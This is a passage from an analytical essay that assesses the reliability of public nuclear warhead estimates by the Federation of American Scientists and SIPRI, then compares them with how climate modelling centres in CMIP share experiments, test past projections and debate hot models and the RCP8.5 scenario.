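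Some people estimate arsenals by dividing a country's plutonium and highly enriched uranium by the amount that one bomb needs. In a 2021 commentary for SIPRI, Kristensen and Korda explain that they use this only as an upper limit, because states keep some material in reserve and warhead designs differ. North Korea, for example, may have produced enough material for at least 90 warheads, but the Notebook estimates that it has assembled about 60. Assuming that all of Israel's material goes into weapons has led to claims of 200 to 400 warheads, while the Notebook estimates 90.

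The Federation of American Scientists is most confident in its estimates for the United States, Britain and France, followed by Russia and then China. It is least confident in those for Pakistan, India, Israel and North Korea. It describes its confidence in words and gives no margins of error, so a reader can't tell whether the estimate of 170 warheads for Pakistan might be off by 20 or by 80.

Some of the evidence is not public. Kristensen and Korda wrote in their commentary that they rely partly on occasional leaks and on private conversations with officials, some of whom do not want their names used, although SIPRI's page on its nuclear data describes them as "based exclusively on publicly available, open-source material". The two now list up to 34 Chinese warheads as deployed, partly because American officials told them privately that Chinese submarines on patrol may carry nuclear warheads.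 Private information may well improve an estimate, but nobody else can check it.

### The American disclosure of 2010

In May 2010 the Obama administration revealed that the American stockpile had contained 5,113 warheads on 30 September 2009. Norris and Kristensen had just drafted a new estimate of 5,100 for the Notebook, 13 fewer than the official number. They later described this result with pride.

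The estimate they had already published is a better test, because they could no longer change it. Kristensen noted in *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* that the official number differed by 87 from their February 2009 estimate of about 5,200. The stockpile was shrinking at the time, so part of the gap may reflect the seven months between the two dates. Either way, their estimate of a number the government had kept secret was off by less than 2 per cent.

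The government also released totals for every year back to 1962, which made it possible to check much older estimates. In 1984 the team estimated that the American arsenal held 26,000 warheads, and it later lowered its figure for that year to 23,717. The true number was 23,459, so the original estimate was about 11 per cent too high and the revised one about 1 per cent. Most of the improvement presumably came from documents the team obtained in between.

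Later disclosures were also close to the Federation's estimates. In September 2020 the Federation estimated the American stockpile at 3,800 warheads, and the government later put it at 3,750 for that month. This was an easier test, because the government had already announced a total of 3,822 for 2017. The Federation of American Scientists' *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency* adds that the figures released in 2021 implied about 2,000 retired warheads, matching the Federation's estimate from the year before.

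These results are impressive, but they all concern the country that publishes most. Even when the total was secret, American officials gave clues. In 2004 they announced that they would cut the 2001 stockpile "nearly in half", and in 2007 they announced another cut of 15 per cent. Pakistan's government offers nothing similar. The nearest thing to a test for Pakistan came in 2011, when the *New York Times* cited people familiar with American assessments who put its arsenal at between the mid-90s and more than 110 weapons. Norris and Kristensen say this largely matched their own estimate, but both figures were outside estimates.

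### China

The Notebook's largest known correction concerns China. In 2006 the Federation of American Scientists reported that the Chinese stockpile appeared to be "only half as big as previously thought", with some 200 warheads. CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, from an Indian disarmament coalition, records the explanation that the estimate changed because of new information, not because China had dismantled half its arsenal. The most respected public figure had therefore probably been about twice the true one for some time before 2006, and no outside disclosure had exposed the error.

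In 2011 a Georgetown University study suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 warheads, many of them in tunnels. Kristensen defended the earlier, much lower estimate in *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons* by calculating how much material 3,000 thermonuclear warheads would need. At 3 to 4 kilograms of plutonium each, they would need 9 to 12 tons, but China had roughly 1.8 tons left for weapons, enough for 450 to 600 warheads. They would also need 45 to 75 tons of highly enriched uranium, and China had about 16.

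Kristensen also criticised how the study counted launchers and read satellite images. The study assumed that every Chinese missile had nuclear warheads, including short-range types that carry conventional explosives. It also identified a valley near Kunming as a base for long-range missiles, with tunnel entrances for their launch vehicles. Kristensen placed a picture of the vehicle over the satellite image at the same scale and concluded that the vehicle could hardly have turned there. He and Norris estimated China's arsenal at about 240 warheads.

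In August 2012 General Robert Kehler, the head of US Strategic Command, which controls America's nuclear forces, told journalists that he did not believe the higher claims and that China had "several hundred" warheads. In *STRATCOM Commander Rejects High Estimates for Chinese Nuclear Arsenal*, Kristensen was pleased that this seemed to fit his estimate of 240. Kehler's statement is good evidence against 3,000 but only weak evidence for 240, because "several hundred" could as easily mean 500. The agreement was also partly circular, since Kristensen acknowledged that he and Norris had based their estimate in part on statements from American intelligence.

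The Pentagon gave a more exact figure in 2020, when it first published an estimate of China's stockpile, putting it in the "low-200s" as of late 2019. The Notebook's figure for that date was 290, and it had risen to 320 by the time of the announcement. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Pentagon's 2020 China Report* (2020) suggested that the Pentagon had counted only "operational" warheads. Without the warheads it had assigned to bombers and to missiles and submarines not yet in service, the Federation's own total fell to about 215.

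This explanation may be correct, but the authors found it after seeing the Pentagon's number. They conceded that if that number covered every warhead China had produced, there were "very confusing factors" in how China armed its missiles. In that case, their estimate was about a third too high.

The Federation's analysts were less reliable at forecasting. They had good reason to distrust American forecasts. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China would have 818 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020. Neither came true. When the Pentagon said in 2020 that China would at least double its stockpile within a decade, the Federation's analysts noted as "good news" that this would leave it below 500. In June 2021 Kristensen and Korda wrote that it remained to be seen whether even the doubling would happen. The Pentagon reported more than 400 warheads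 in 2022 and more than 600 in 2024, so the official forecast had been wrong again, this time because it was too low.

### Silos without visible warheads

The Federation's analysts helped uncover the expansion. In 2019 they noticed silo construction at Jilantai, a missile training range in northern China, and the Pentagon agreed in its 2020 report that the site was probably for developing silo-based missiles. In 2021 non-governmental researchers, including some who write the Notebook, used commercial satellite images to document three new silo fields. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) lists 320 silos for solid-fuel missiles. China has neither denied nor properly acknowledged the fields.

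This was probably the most valuable thing the group had done since its early freedom-of-information work, because it gave the public evidence that did not depend on any government. But a satellite image of a silo does not show whether there is a missile inside or a warhead on the missile. In early 2025 the group assumed that 30 of the silos held missiles, and in December the Pentagon said more than 100 did.

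The same problem affects the total. For 2025 the authors could assign 468 warheads to launchers they thought were in service, but the Pentagon had reported more than 600. They added 132 warheads, listed as "produced for incoming delivery systems", to reach a total of 600. In a note to the table, they said they could not reproduce the Pentagon's number from the forces they could see and had assumed the gap was new warheads waiting for missiles. More than a fifth of their estimate therefore relied on an official figure whose basis they had not seen.

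Kristensen, Korda and colleagues had the same difficulty a year later. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026), they estimate about 620 warheads, but say they can reach a total above 600 only by assigning up to 160 to the new silos. The assumption is plausible, since a country that builds hundreds of silos needs to make the warheads in advance. A lower figure based only on visible launchers might well have been less accurate, but it would have been independent of the Pentagon's. As it is, a reader who sees "about 600" from both the Pentagon and the Federation may mistake the agreement for confirmation.

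Some critics think both numbers are much too low. One is Schneider (2026), a former Pentagon official now at the National Institute for Public Policy. In *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, he points out that if more than 100 silos hold missiles, China has at least 70 more armed silos than the Federation assumed. If each missile carries several warheads, the undercount would be several times larger. He asks how the Pentagon can then report that production has slowed, and suggests that Chinese disinformation, "deep state" analysis or both may explain its low count.

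His point about the silos is fair, but it affects the total less than he implies. The 2025 count included 132 extra warheads partly to arm those silos. Loading 70 more missiles with one warhead each would move 70 warheads from one line of the table to another and leave the total at 600. Several warheads on each missile would be a serious problem for the estimate, and nobody outside China can rule this out.

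Schneider also cites a forecast of 6,328 to 8,260 Chinese warheads by 2035. Kristensen's 2011 argument still applies to it. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimated in 2023 that China had about 2.9 tonnes of plutonium for weapons. The Notebook estimates that China's stocks of plutonium and uranium could support around 1,000 warheads by about 2030, and that going much further would require new production. China is building reactors that could supply it, but the forecast would still require an enormous increase in a few years.

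### Strategic Command's figure for Russia

In March 2026 the head of Strategic Command, Admiral Richard Correll, told Congress that Russia had about 4,600 warheads, of which 2,600 were strategic and "up to 2,000" were for shorter-range forces. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* called this the command's first disclosure of its internal estimate. According to the Notebook, no part of the American government had published such a total for more than thirty years.

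The Federation's previous estimate of the Russian stockpile, for January 2025, was 4,309 warheads. Its count of 2,606 strategic warheads matched Correll's statement, but it needed more non-strategic warheads to get near 4,600. It raised its non-strategic estimate, which brought the total to about 4,400. It went no higher because "up to 2,000" is an upper limit for non-strategic warheads, and American intelligence had for years given a range of 1,000 to 2,000. The Federation reasoned that if Russia has fewer than 2,000, the total must be below 4,600.

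Correll's number can serve as a check on 4,309, which the authors had published without knowing it. They were about 6 per cent lower. The table compares this result with the earlier ones:

| Arsenal | The team's estimate | Figure for comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1984 | 26,000 (later 23,717) | 23,459, disclosed by the US | 11 per cent too high (later 1 per cent) |
| United States, 2009 | about 5,200 | 5,113, disclosed by the US | 2 per cent too high |
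| United States, 2020 | 3,800 | 3,750, disclosed by the US | 1 per cent too high |
| China, late 2019 | 290 | "low-200s", estimated by the Pentagon | about a third higher, if both counted the same things |
| Russia, January 2025 | 4,309 | about 4,600, estimated by Strategic Command | 6 per cent lower |

Only the American rows compare an estimate with the actual number. The Pentagon and Strategic Command have spy satellites and intercepted messages, but their figures for China and Russia are also estimates and could be wrong.

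The new estimate of 4,400 cannot be tested against Correll's 4,600, because the authors used his number, which came from the American military, and raised their own estimate towards it. In the same article, they warn that governments and outside experts often build on each other's estimates without readers knowing, which can create an "echo chamber". They add that most public information about Russian warhead numbers comes from the American military, which tends to prefer higher, worst-case estimates.

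The Federation had good reason to adjust its estimate, because non-strategic warheads were the part of the count it knew least about and the new evidence came from an agency that knows more. It also told readers exactly what it had done, which is the best defence against an echo chamber. The total of 4,400 is probably a better estimate than 4,309, but it is less useful for checking American claims about Russia, which is one of the main reasons to have an outside provider. The Federation could serve both purposes by publishing two totals, one based on its own evidence and one adjusted to official statements.

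Official numbers also change as people repeat them. Correll said that Russia had "up to 2,000" tactical weapons. About five weeks later, in April 2026, Gebara (2026), an Air Force general responsible for strategic deterrence, told a House committee that it had "approximately 2,000". A reader of the general's testimony would mistake the upper limit for a central estimate.

In 2020, US Strategic Command predicted that Russia's arsenal of non-strategic nuclear weapons would grow significantly. The Federation's researchers saw no evidence of this and said so for years. They seem to have been right, as the State Department reported in March 2026 that there were still no indications of a large increase.

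### One team behind two famous sources

SIPRI also publishes an annual count of the world's nuclear warheads, which news reports often cite. Kristensen and Korda write this count too. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the nuclear chapter of SIPRI's Yearbook, explains in its first footnote that the tables summarize findings published in the Nuclear Notebook and on the Federation's website. Norris contributed to the chapter from 1985 to 2000, and Kristensen took over in 2001.

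Unsurprisingly, both organizations counted 12,187 warheads in January 2026, with 9,745 in military stockpiles. SIPRI lists 4,012 as deployed and the Federation's page lists 3,912, but the difference of 100 matches the number of American bombs at bases in Europe, which the Federation lists in a separate column. A third publication, the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, comes from the charity Norwegian People's Aid "in cooperation with the Federation of American Scientists" (*World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow*, 2026).

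SIPRI discloses this overlap by listing Kristensen's positions at both institutions on its website. But the chapter uses the phrase "SIPRI estimates" throughout, and a journalist who checks the Federation's number against SIPRI's will be consulting the same people twice. Any mistake in the Notebook will normally appear in the Yearbook too.

The arrangement keeps two teams from competing for the same few grants and the few analysts who can do this work. It also brings the figures to readers who might distrust an American organization, because SIPRI publishes the Yearbook in Russian, Chinese and Arabic translations. Other experts review each Notebook before publication and catch some errors, but they do not usually redo the count from scratch. For most of the nine countries, the only other regular counts come from intelligence agencies.

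The Federation's small team also makes minor errors. Its web page gives the world total for the start of 2026 as 12,187 in one place and 12,321 in another. Its table lists no deployed Indian warheads and 178 in storage, although India's stockpile is 190. SIPRI's table lists the missing 12 as deployed.

### Less data and less money

The Federation is losing some of its best evidence. President Putin suspended Russia's part in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Russia says it will keep to the limits for now, but it no longer has to report anything. The Federation expects confidence in its strategic estimates to decline as the 2022 data grow older. Russia has also blocked foreign access to several websites its researchers used to consult.

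America's allies have become more secretive as well. In 2021 Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 warheads to 260 and said it would stop publishing the numbers of its warheads and deployed missiles. France made a similar decision in early 2026. The Notebook still estimates 225 warheads for Britain, but concedes that an increase would now be difficult to confirm. Government plans are a poor substitute for disclosure, since Britain had earlier promised to reduce its stockpile to no more than 180 by the mid-2020s and, according to the Notebook, this reduction probably never happened.

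The United States published the size of its stockpile for several years after 2010, stopped in 2019, resumed in 2021, refused for the next two years and resumed again in 2024. The last official number was 3,748 warheads, for September 2023. Only these three countries have ever declared their stockpiles, so further secrecy would remove the only outside checks on the Notebook's accuracy.

Funding has also become less certain. The MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, had supported work on nuclear risks for more than forty years, and the Federation was among its grantees. In 2021 its board decided to leave the field by the end of 2023. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* reports that the board no longer saw "a line of sight" to the goal the foundation had set in 2015, which was to end production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminate the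 stocks by 2025. The programme had given $104 million to 87 organizations since 2014. MacArthur supplied a quarter of the Arms Control Association's $1.6 million budget.

The MacArthur Foundation spent more than $30 million on closing grants, including one to the Federation, and the Notebook survived. It now lists the Carnegie Corporation, the New-Land Foundation, the Prospect Hill Foundation, Ploughshares and individual donors as its supporters. Still, the episode exposed a weakness of philanthropic funding for data. MacArthur had funded the field to change the world's stocks of nuclear material, and it left when that looked unlikely, regardless of how well anyone was counting warheads. SIPRI's grant from the Swedish parliament can also shrink, but it does not depend on whether disarmament is going well.

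### Advocates whose figures officials use

The Federation of American Scientists has always taken positions on policy. Scientists who had built the atomic bomb founded it in 1945, and it says it works to "advocate for responsible reductions of nuclear arsenals". On its page of warhead totals, it also states that the nuclear-armed countries are in conflict with the spirit of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2025 Korda and Knight-Boyle published a report on America's planned new land-based missile, titled *The Two-hundred Billion Dollar Boondoggle*. Kristensen and Korda then cited the report in SIPRI's Yearbook, where they wrote that officials had dismissed apparently viable and much cheaper alternatives.

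Officials use the figures anyway. Senator John Kerry quoted the Notebook's estimate of Russian non-strategic weapons during the Senate's work on New START in December 2010, according to Kristensen's *Nuclear Research Highlighted by Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2011). The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*, written for members of both parties, takes its number of deployed Russian warheads from the Federation. Norris and Kristensen say that analysts in India and Pakistan use the Notebook as their benchmark for the other country's arsenal.

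Officials use outside estimates partly for convenience. Those who know the classified number cannot say it in public, but they can quote an outsider's. A figure with a published method is also easier to defend in a hearing than one an intelligence agency gives without explanation.

The Federation's views could still affect its work. Schneider calls it "left of center" and thinks it plays down China's arsenal. Its counts show no consistent tilt, since its 2019 number for China was higher than the Pentagon's and its 2025 number for Russia was lower than Strategic Command's. Its forecasts give more reason for suspicion. In 2020 and 2021 its analysts doubted that China would build as fast as the Pentagon expected, and China built faster. Past American exaggeration is enough to explain the mistake, but people who hoped for smaller arsenals may also have found the slower forecast easier to believe.

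## Climate modelling groups: shared experiments and published results

Four people produce the best-known count of the world's nuclear warheads, and few others outside government could redo it. Many more people work on climate projections. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) expects more than 30 modelling centres, most of them publicly funded, to take part in its current round. Each centre runs the same experiments with its own model and publishes the results.

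### What a climate model computes

A climate model divides the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice into a grid of boxes and stores quantities such as temperature, moisture and wind speed for each box. A supercomputer applies the laws of motion and thermodynamics to work out how much heat, air and water pass between neighbouring boxes in a short interval. It then updates every box and repeats the calculation until it has simulated decades or centuries. The averages and extremes of this simulated weather are the model's climate. A model can estimate how often heavy rain will fall in Paris, but it can't predict whether it will rain there on a given day in 2070.

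According to *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025), the grid boxes in climate models have shrunk from tens of degrees across to around a quarter of a degree, or some 28 kilometres at the equator. Most clouds are still much smaller than this, so modellers use formulas that estimate the cloud in a box from its average conditions, and they tune uncertain numbers in those formulas until the model behaves realistically. Two competent groups can choose different formulas, and their models will then warm by different amounts for the same rise in carbon dioxide.

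The main scientific reason for running many models is that with only one, nobody could tell whether a result came from well-understood physics or from one group's treatment of clouds. Governments also want their own experts and detailed results for their own regions. The groups borrow code and ideas from each other, so their models are not fully independent, and agreement among 30 of them is weaker evidence than it sounds. It is still stronger evidence than agreement between SIPRI and the Federation of American Scientists on nuclear warheads, because the same people write both of those counts.

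### From shared experiments to the IPCC

A centre that wants to take part in CMIP must first run a standard set of simulations. Most of them date from earlier rounds, so researchers can also compare new models with old ones. These are the main ones in the current round:

| Simulation | Conditions | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Everything stays as it was in 1850 | 400 years or more | To measure natural ups and downs, and any drift in the model |
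| Historical | Greenhouse gases, pollution, volcanoes and sunlight change as they really did | 1850–2021 | To compare the model with the observed climate |
| Gradual increase | Carbon dioxide rises by 1 per cent a year | 150 years | To measure warming while the gas is still rising |
| Sudden increase | Carbon dioxide jumps to four times its 1850 level | 300 years or more | To estimate the eventual warming |
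| Atmosphere only | Sea temperatures and sea ice follow observations | 1979–2021 | To test the atmosphere without errors from the model's ocean |

The control run keeps a model's inputs constant, so its climate should show no long-term trend. If it warms by half a degree a century anyway, part of the warming in the model's other runs is probably an error too. In the gradual run, carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year and doubles after about 70 years. The warming at that point is the transient climate response. Lange (2022) explains in *Too Hot To Be True?* that equilibrium climate sensitivity is the long-term warming from a doubling. Modellers can estimate it by roughly halving the eventual warming from the sudden quadrupling.

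CMIP also recommends that all centres use the same input data on greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions, the sun and land use, so that any disagreement between models comes from the models themselves. But a mistake in shared inputs can affect every centre. In February 2026 CMIP told the centres about a mismatch between the ozone data for the control run and for the historical run (CMIP, 2026). The corrected file contained about 10 per cent more ozone for the historical period, and CMIP asked centres that had used the data to repeat their simulations if they could. In April it replaced the emissions files for two future scenarios because they wrongly set emissions from burning vegetation to zero. CMIP handles such reports on a public website, where outsiders can read the discussion and raise problems.

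Each centre must then register a description of its model and convert its results to a standard file format, so a program written to read rainfall from one model can be used on all the others. Software checks the files, and CMIP may remove those with serious faults from its search index. The files go into the Earth System Grid Federation, an open archive spread over computers in many countries. In a *Guest post* for the website Carbon Brief, Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) expect the current round to produce more than five million gigabytes, which would take two and a half years to download over a fast connection.

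Scientists who had no part in building the models analyse these results and publish papers, which the IPCC then assesses. This lets people test a model without asking its makers for permission. But Dunne and colleagues point out that the modelling centres bear most of the cost while the analysts get the credit for the papers.

The sixth round of CMIP, which supplied the IPCC's 2021 report, overloaded the centres. It endorsed 22 specialist projects, each with its own requests for experiments and data, and many centres tried to finish everything in time for the IPCC. For the seventh round, CMIP has chosen a smaller, optional set of experiments, called the Assessment Fast Track, for the coming report. About 40 other specialist projects can now work at their own pace.

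The schedule is still tight. CMIP had planned to open the archive to the new results on 11 May 2026 but did not do so until 4 June. That month, *What's next*, published by CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centres, reported that the first results were starting to arrive and that most were due in the second half of the year. Experts were to review the first draft of the IPCC's report on climate science between August and October, so the draft they saw probably included few of the new results. Governments had not agreed when the IPCC should finish, and CMIP says it cannot set a definitive timetable until they do.

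### Old projections and later warming

Modellers routinely compare their models with the past climate, but they may have tuned the models to match it. A projection published before the warming happened is a better test because modellers could not have adjusted it to fit the observations. The Federation's February 2009 warhead estimate was a better test than its unpublished draft for the same reason.

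*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) examined 17 projections of global temperature. Fourteen came from scientific papers published between 1970 and 1993, and three from the IPCC's first three reports. The paper compared each projection with five records of observed temperature, from the year of publication to 2017 or the end of the projection. It counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero.

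Ten of the 17 passed. Four of the others projected too much warming and three too little. But a projection can fail because its authors misunderstood the climate or because they guessed wrongly how much gas people would emit, and only the physics is the modellers' job. To separate the two, the researchers divided the warming by the change in forcing, which is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences trap, in watts per square metre. They multiplied the result by 3.7, the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, to express it as a temperature:

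implied transient climate response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

The best-known case is the projection that James Hansen and his colleagues at NASA published in 1988. Their middle scenario, which they thought perhaps the most plausible, overestimated the later warming by about 54 per cent. Its forcing also grew 27 per cent faster than in reality, mainly because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. Adjusting for that difference reduces the excess to about 21 per cent (1.54 ÷ 1.27 = 1.21). For example, if the real world warmed by 0.18°C a decade while forcing grew by 0.40 watts, the implied warming from doubled carbon dioxide, which adds 3.7 watts, would be about 1.7°C (3.7 × 0.18 ÷ 0.40). Hansen's scenario, with 0.277°C of warming and 0.508 watts of forcing, would give about 2.0°C.

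The remaining 21 per cent was within the uncertainty, so the projection passed. Part of that 21 per cent may arise because the models gave air temperatures everywhere, while the observations use water temperatures at sea. Measuring both in the same way would lower modelled trends by about 7 per cent.

After the correction, 14 of the 17 projections passed. This is strong evidence that the models had the basic physics right, especially as several of the projections date from the 1970s, when many people thought the world had been cooling. But the improvement from 10 to 14 is less impressive than it looks, because the projections' average skill score was 0.69 both before and after the correction. Hausfather and colleagues gave each projection this score, in which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no warming.

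It did not rise, because some projections had been accurate partly by luck. Several from the 1970s ignored the time the ocean takes to warm, which exaggerated the response to carbon dioxide, but they also left out other greenhouse gases, so the errors roughly cancelled. One projection from 1970 scored 0.91 for warming alone and 0.41 once the researchers divided the warming by forcing.

One of the four researchers, Gavin Schmidt, worked at the NASA institute that produced Hansen's projection and now directs it, so he was partly evaluating his own employer's work. The team published its code and data, which makes this less of a concern.

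The test also covers only the average global temperature, and models do worse on regional patterns. In recent decades the eastern Pacific has cooled slightly while the western Pacific has warmed strongly, which is the opposite of what the models show on average. Dunne and colleagues report that the observed trends there and in the Southern Ocean lie at the edge of the range from the sixth round's models or outside it. Since the tropical Pacific affects weather around the world, this is a serious weakness for anyone planning for one region's future climate.

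### Berkeley Earth

Any such test assumes that the observed temperatures are right. Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, was not sure they were. Sceptics argued that the existing records used too few weather stations, that many stations were badly placed or stood in growing cities, and that scientists had adjusted the readings in ways that exaggerated the warming. In 2010 Muller started a project, now called Berkeley Earth, to build a temperature record from scratch. A foundation set up by Charles Koch, an industrialist who had long supported opponents of climate policy, gave the project $150,000 of its early funding.

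Muller's team used almost all the available stations, several times as many as earlier groups, and automated the adjustments. It repeated the analysis using only rural stations and compared well-placed stations with poorly placed ones. In October 2011 it announced that the land had warmed by about 1°C since the mid-1950s, closely matching the existing records. In July 2012, Muller wrote in the *New York Times* that he was a converted sceptic and that humans had caused almost all of the warming.

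The result was persuasive because it went against what Muller had suspected and what some of his funders would have liked, so readers did not have to trust anyone's statement of neutrality. It also showed that an outsider could rebuild the figures from the raw data, which nobody can do for China's military budget. The evidence for his claim about the cause of the warming was weaker. It rested largely on how closely the temperature curve followed the rise in carbon dioxide, and climate scientists already had better arguments for the same conclusion.

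Not every critic accepted the new record. Anthony Watts, a blogger who had documented badly placed American weather stations, said in advance that he would accept whatever the project found, then rejected its findings. But the record has become standard, and it was one of the five that Hausfather and colleagues used to test the old projections.

### Models that ran too hot

In the sixth round, some models had unusually high equilibrium climate sensitivity, a problem that openness alone could not solve. Most models in earlier rounds had a sensitivity between 2°C and 4.5°C. In 2019, 10 of the 55 new models were above 5°C, according to *Tackling "Too Hot" Climate Models* (2022). More detailed treatments of clouds, water and ice seem to have raised the sensitivity of some of them.

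Scientists can also estimate sensitivity from the warming since the nineteenth century, from ancient climates such as the last ice age, and from direct study of how clouds respond to heat. In its 2021 report, the IPCC combined these lines of evidence and judged that sensitivity was likely between 2.5°C and 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C. This range was narrower than the likely range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C it gave in 2013, even though the models' estimates had spread further apart.

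Until then, scientists had usually given every model equal weight when averaging their results, a practice known as "model democracy". The hot models made this hard to defend. If 45 models averaged 3.3°C and the other ten averaged 5.3°C, those ten would raise the overall average to about 3.7°C, despite the weak evidence for their higher figures. The number of models in the archive also depends on how many centres choose to take part, which is unrelated to the climate. The IPCC therefore gave more weight to models that agreed with the other evidence.

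On balance, the IPCC was probably right to weight the models unequally, because equal weighting is also a judgment and a harder one to justify. There is still a reasonable case against the IPCC's approach. Some hot models came from highly respected centres, and CLEX (2021), an Australian research centre on climate extremes, argued that their results "can't be rejected out of hand". A model with an unlikely sensitivity can still simulate rainfall or storms better than other models. Unequal weighting also requires someone to decide which evidence counts, which gives critics another decision to examine for bias.

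The IPCC's solution worked for global temperature, but many other researchers study local floods, heatwaves or harvests. Carbon Brief's *Guest post* on hot models explains that they need daily weather from the models themselves. Many kept using the whole set of models. Climate Foresight's *The "hot model" problem* mentions work on marine life that projected 18°C of warming by 2300 and a mass extinction in the ocean, an outcome scientists consider extremely unlikely. *Climate simulations* (2022), a *Nature* comment led by Hausfather, urged everyone else to follow the IPCC's example.

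One remedy is to study the effects of a given amount of warming, such as 2°C, regardless of when it occurs. A hot model reaches 2°C too early, but its projection of a world at 2°C may still be useful. Someone still has to tell users this. According to BloombergQuint's *Why Are Some Climate Models Running Red Hot?*, the comment raised the concern that no one was responsible for keeping hot models out of research where they might mislead. CMIP checks whether files have the right format but leaves users to judge whether a model's results are believable.

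### The dispute over high-emission scenarios

A climate model cannot predict how much coal people will burn, so for projections CMIP's scenario group gives every modelling centre the same set of possible emission paths. Each result estimates how much the world will warm if emissions follow a given path. Other people who use the figures often leave out that condition.

The most disputed path is RCP8.5, named after the 8.5 watts per square metre of forcing it reaches in 2100. Published in 2011, it describes a world with no climate policy and very high fossil fuel use. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, explain that it stood at roughly the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then available. Global emissions had grown by 30 per cent in the previous decade and coal use by nearly 50 per cent, so continued rapid growth seemed realistic. In 2013 the IPCC's best estimate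 of warming under RCP8.5 was 4.3°C by the end of the century.

Many researchers then described this path as "business as usual", which made a bad case look like the expected one. Emissions growth slowed in the 2010s. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued that the five-fold increase in coal use the scenario required was exceptionally unlikely. In 2020 Hausfather and Glen Peters asked scientists to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome.

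*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) set out seven new emissions paths in April and dropped emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 as implausible. In May President Trump declared that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. He presumably meant the IPCC, which does not write the scenarios and had made no such admission. A projection of what would happen on one emissions path is also not wrong merely because people took a different path. But Trump had a better point in his executive order of May 2025, when he said that agencies misled people by treating RCP8.5 as a likely outcome, since many climate scientists had said the same.

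Schmidt replied to the critics in a blog post, *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (Schmidt, 2026), where he argued that modellers need a high-emissions path, however unlikely it is. Strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation, and in the sixth round only the highest path produced 4°C of warming in enough models to show what such a world would be like. High emissions can also compensate for other errors in the models. Models of the Greenland ice sheet simulated slower melting than observed even under RCP8.5, so a more moderate path could have understated the danger.

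Roger Pielke Jr., one of the scenario's best-known critics, replied in the comments that he had always accepted such exploratory uses. He objected to treating the scenario as plausible when it assumed an enormous return to coal. He and Schmidt therefore disagree less about science than their tone suggests. Schmidt conceded that banks and consultants had used CMIP's projections as if they were predictions, and that about a decade was far too long to wait for updated scenarios.

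*On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, attributes about 0.7°C of the roughly 1.7°C gap between RCP8.5 and the new medium path to progress in policy and technology. The medium path continues current policies and leads to about 2.8°C in 2100, while the older no-policy scenarios averaged about 3.5°C. The remaining 1.0°C of the gap exists because RCP8.5 was never the likely outcome. Supporters of climate policy sometimes present the end of RCP8.5 as proof of how much has been achieved, but the comparison largely supports the critics' complaint about how people had used the scenario.

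Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, finds that the new emissions paths lead to between 1.6°C and 3.3°C of warming in 2100. He ran the highest paths from the three previous rounds through the same simple model, and they all led to between 4.6°C and 4.9°C. Warming on the new high path could still exceed 4°C if the climate is more sensitive than expected.

The scenario group gives no probabilities, and warns that even the medium path is not a forecast of the most likely future. That is honest, since nobody can calculate the odds that a future government will repeal its climate laws. But a city deciding how high to build a sea wall has to plan for some path, and if CMIP won't say which is likely, planners will choose one themselves. Some of the misuse of RCP8.5 probably began this way, and the medium path could be misused too.

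### Cuts to American centres and data

Public funding lets the centres give their results away, but it also exposes them to governments that dislike those results. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would dismantle the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, a leading American modelling centre. By early June 2026 a judge had said that it could not, but Waldman (2026) warned in *A judge said the Trump administration can't dismantle a weather research center* that the damage might already be done.

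After the ruling, on 20 August, one of the country's largest environmental groups filed a lawsuit calling the closure unlawful and "politically motivated", according to a summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, *Lawsuit Seeks to Block Closure of Top Federal Climate Research Center* (2026). It was the second federal case over the centre (Heltzell, *Environmental group sues over plan to shutter NCAR*, 2026).

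Other American providers have also suffered setbacks. In May 2025 the government ended the lease on the New York offices of Schmidt's NASA institute, which produces one of the main temperature records. The same month the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) said it would stop updating its database of disasters costing at least a billion dollars. Climate Central, a nonprofit, revived the database that autumn after hiring the scientist who had run it.

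Having many centres limits the harm from losing one. If the Colorado centre closed, CMIP would lose a major model and the people who understand it, but the other centres could still run the experiments, and the Colorado centre's earlier results would remain in the archive. Several groups also produce temperature records. NASA and NOAA produce two of the five that Hausfather and colleagues used, and a British record and Berkeley Earth's would survive without them.

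The shared parts of the system have less protection. A group at the US Department of Energy's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory maintains the online catalogue of input data for every centre, and six of the 19 scientists who wrote the plan for the current round worked at American institutions. Another country could take over this work, but probably not quickly enough for a round of experiments already under way.

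## The IPCC: from model results to findings that governments accept

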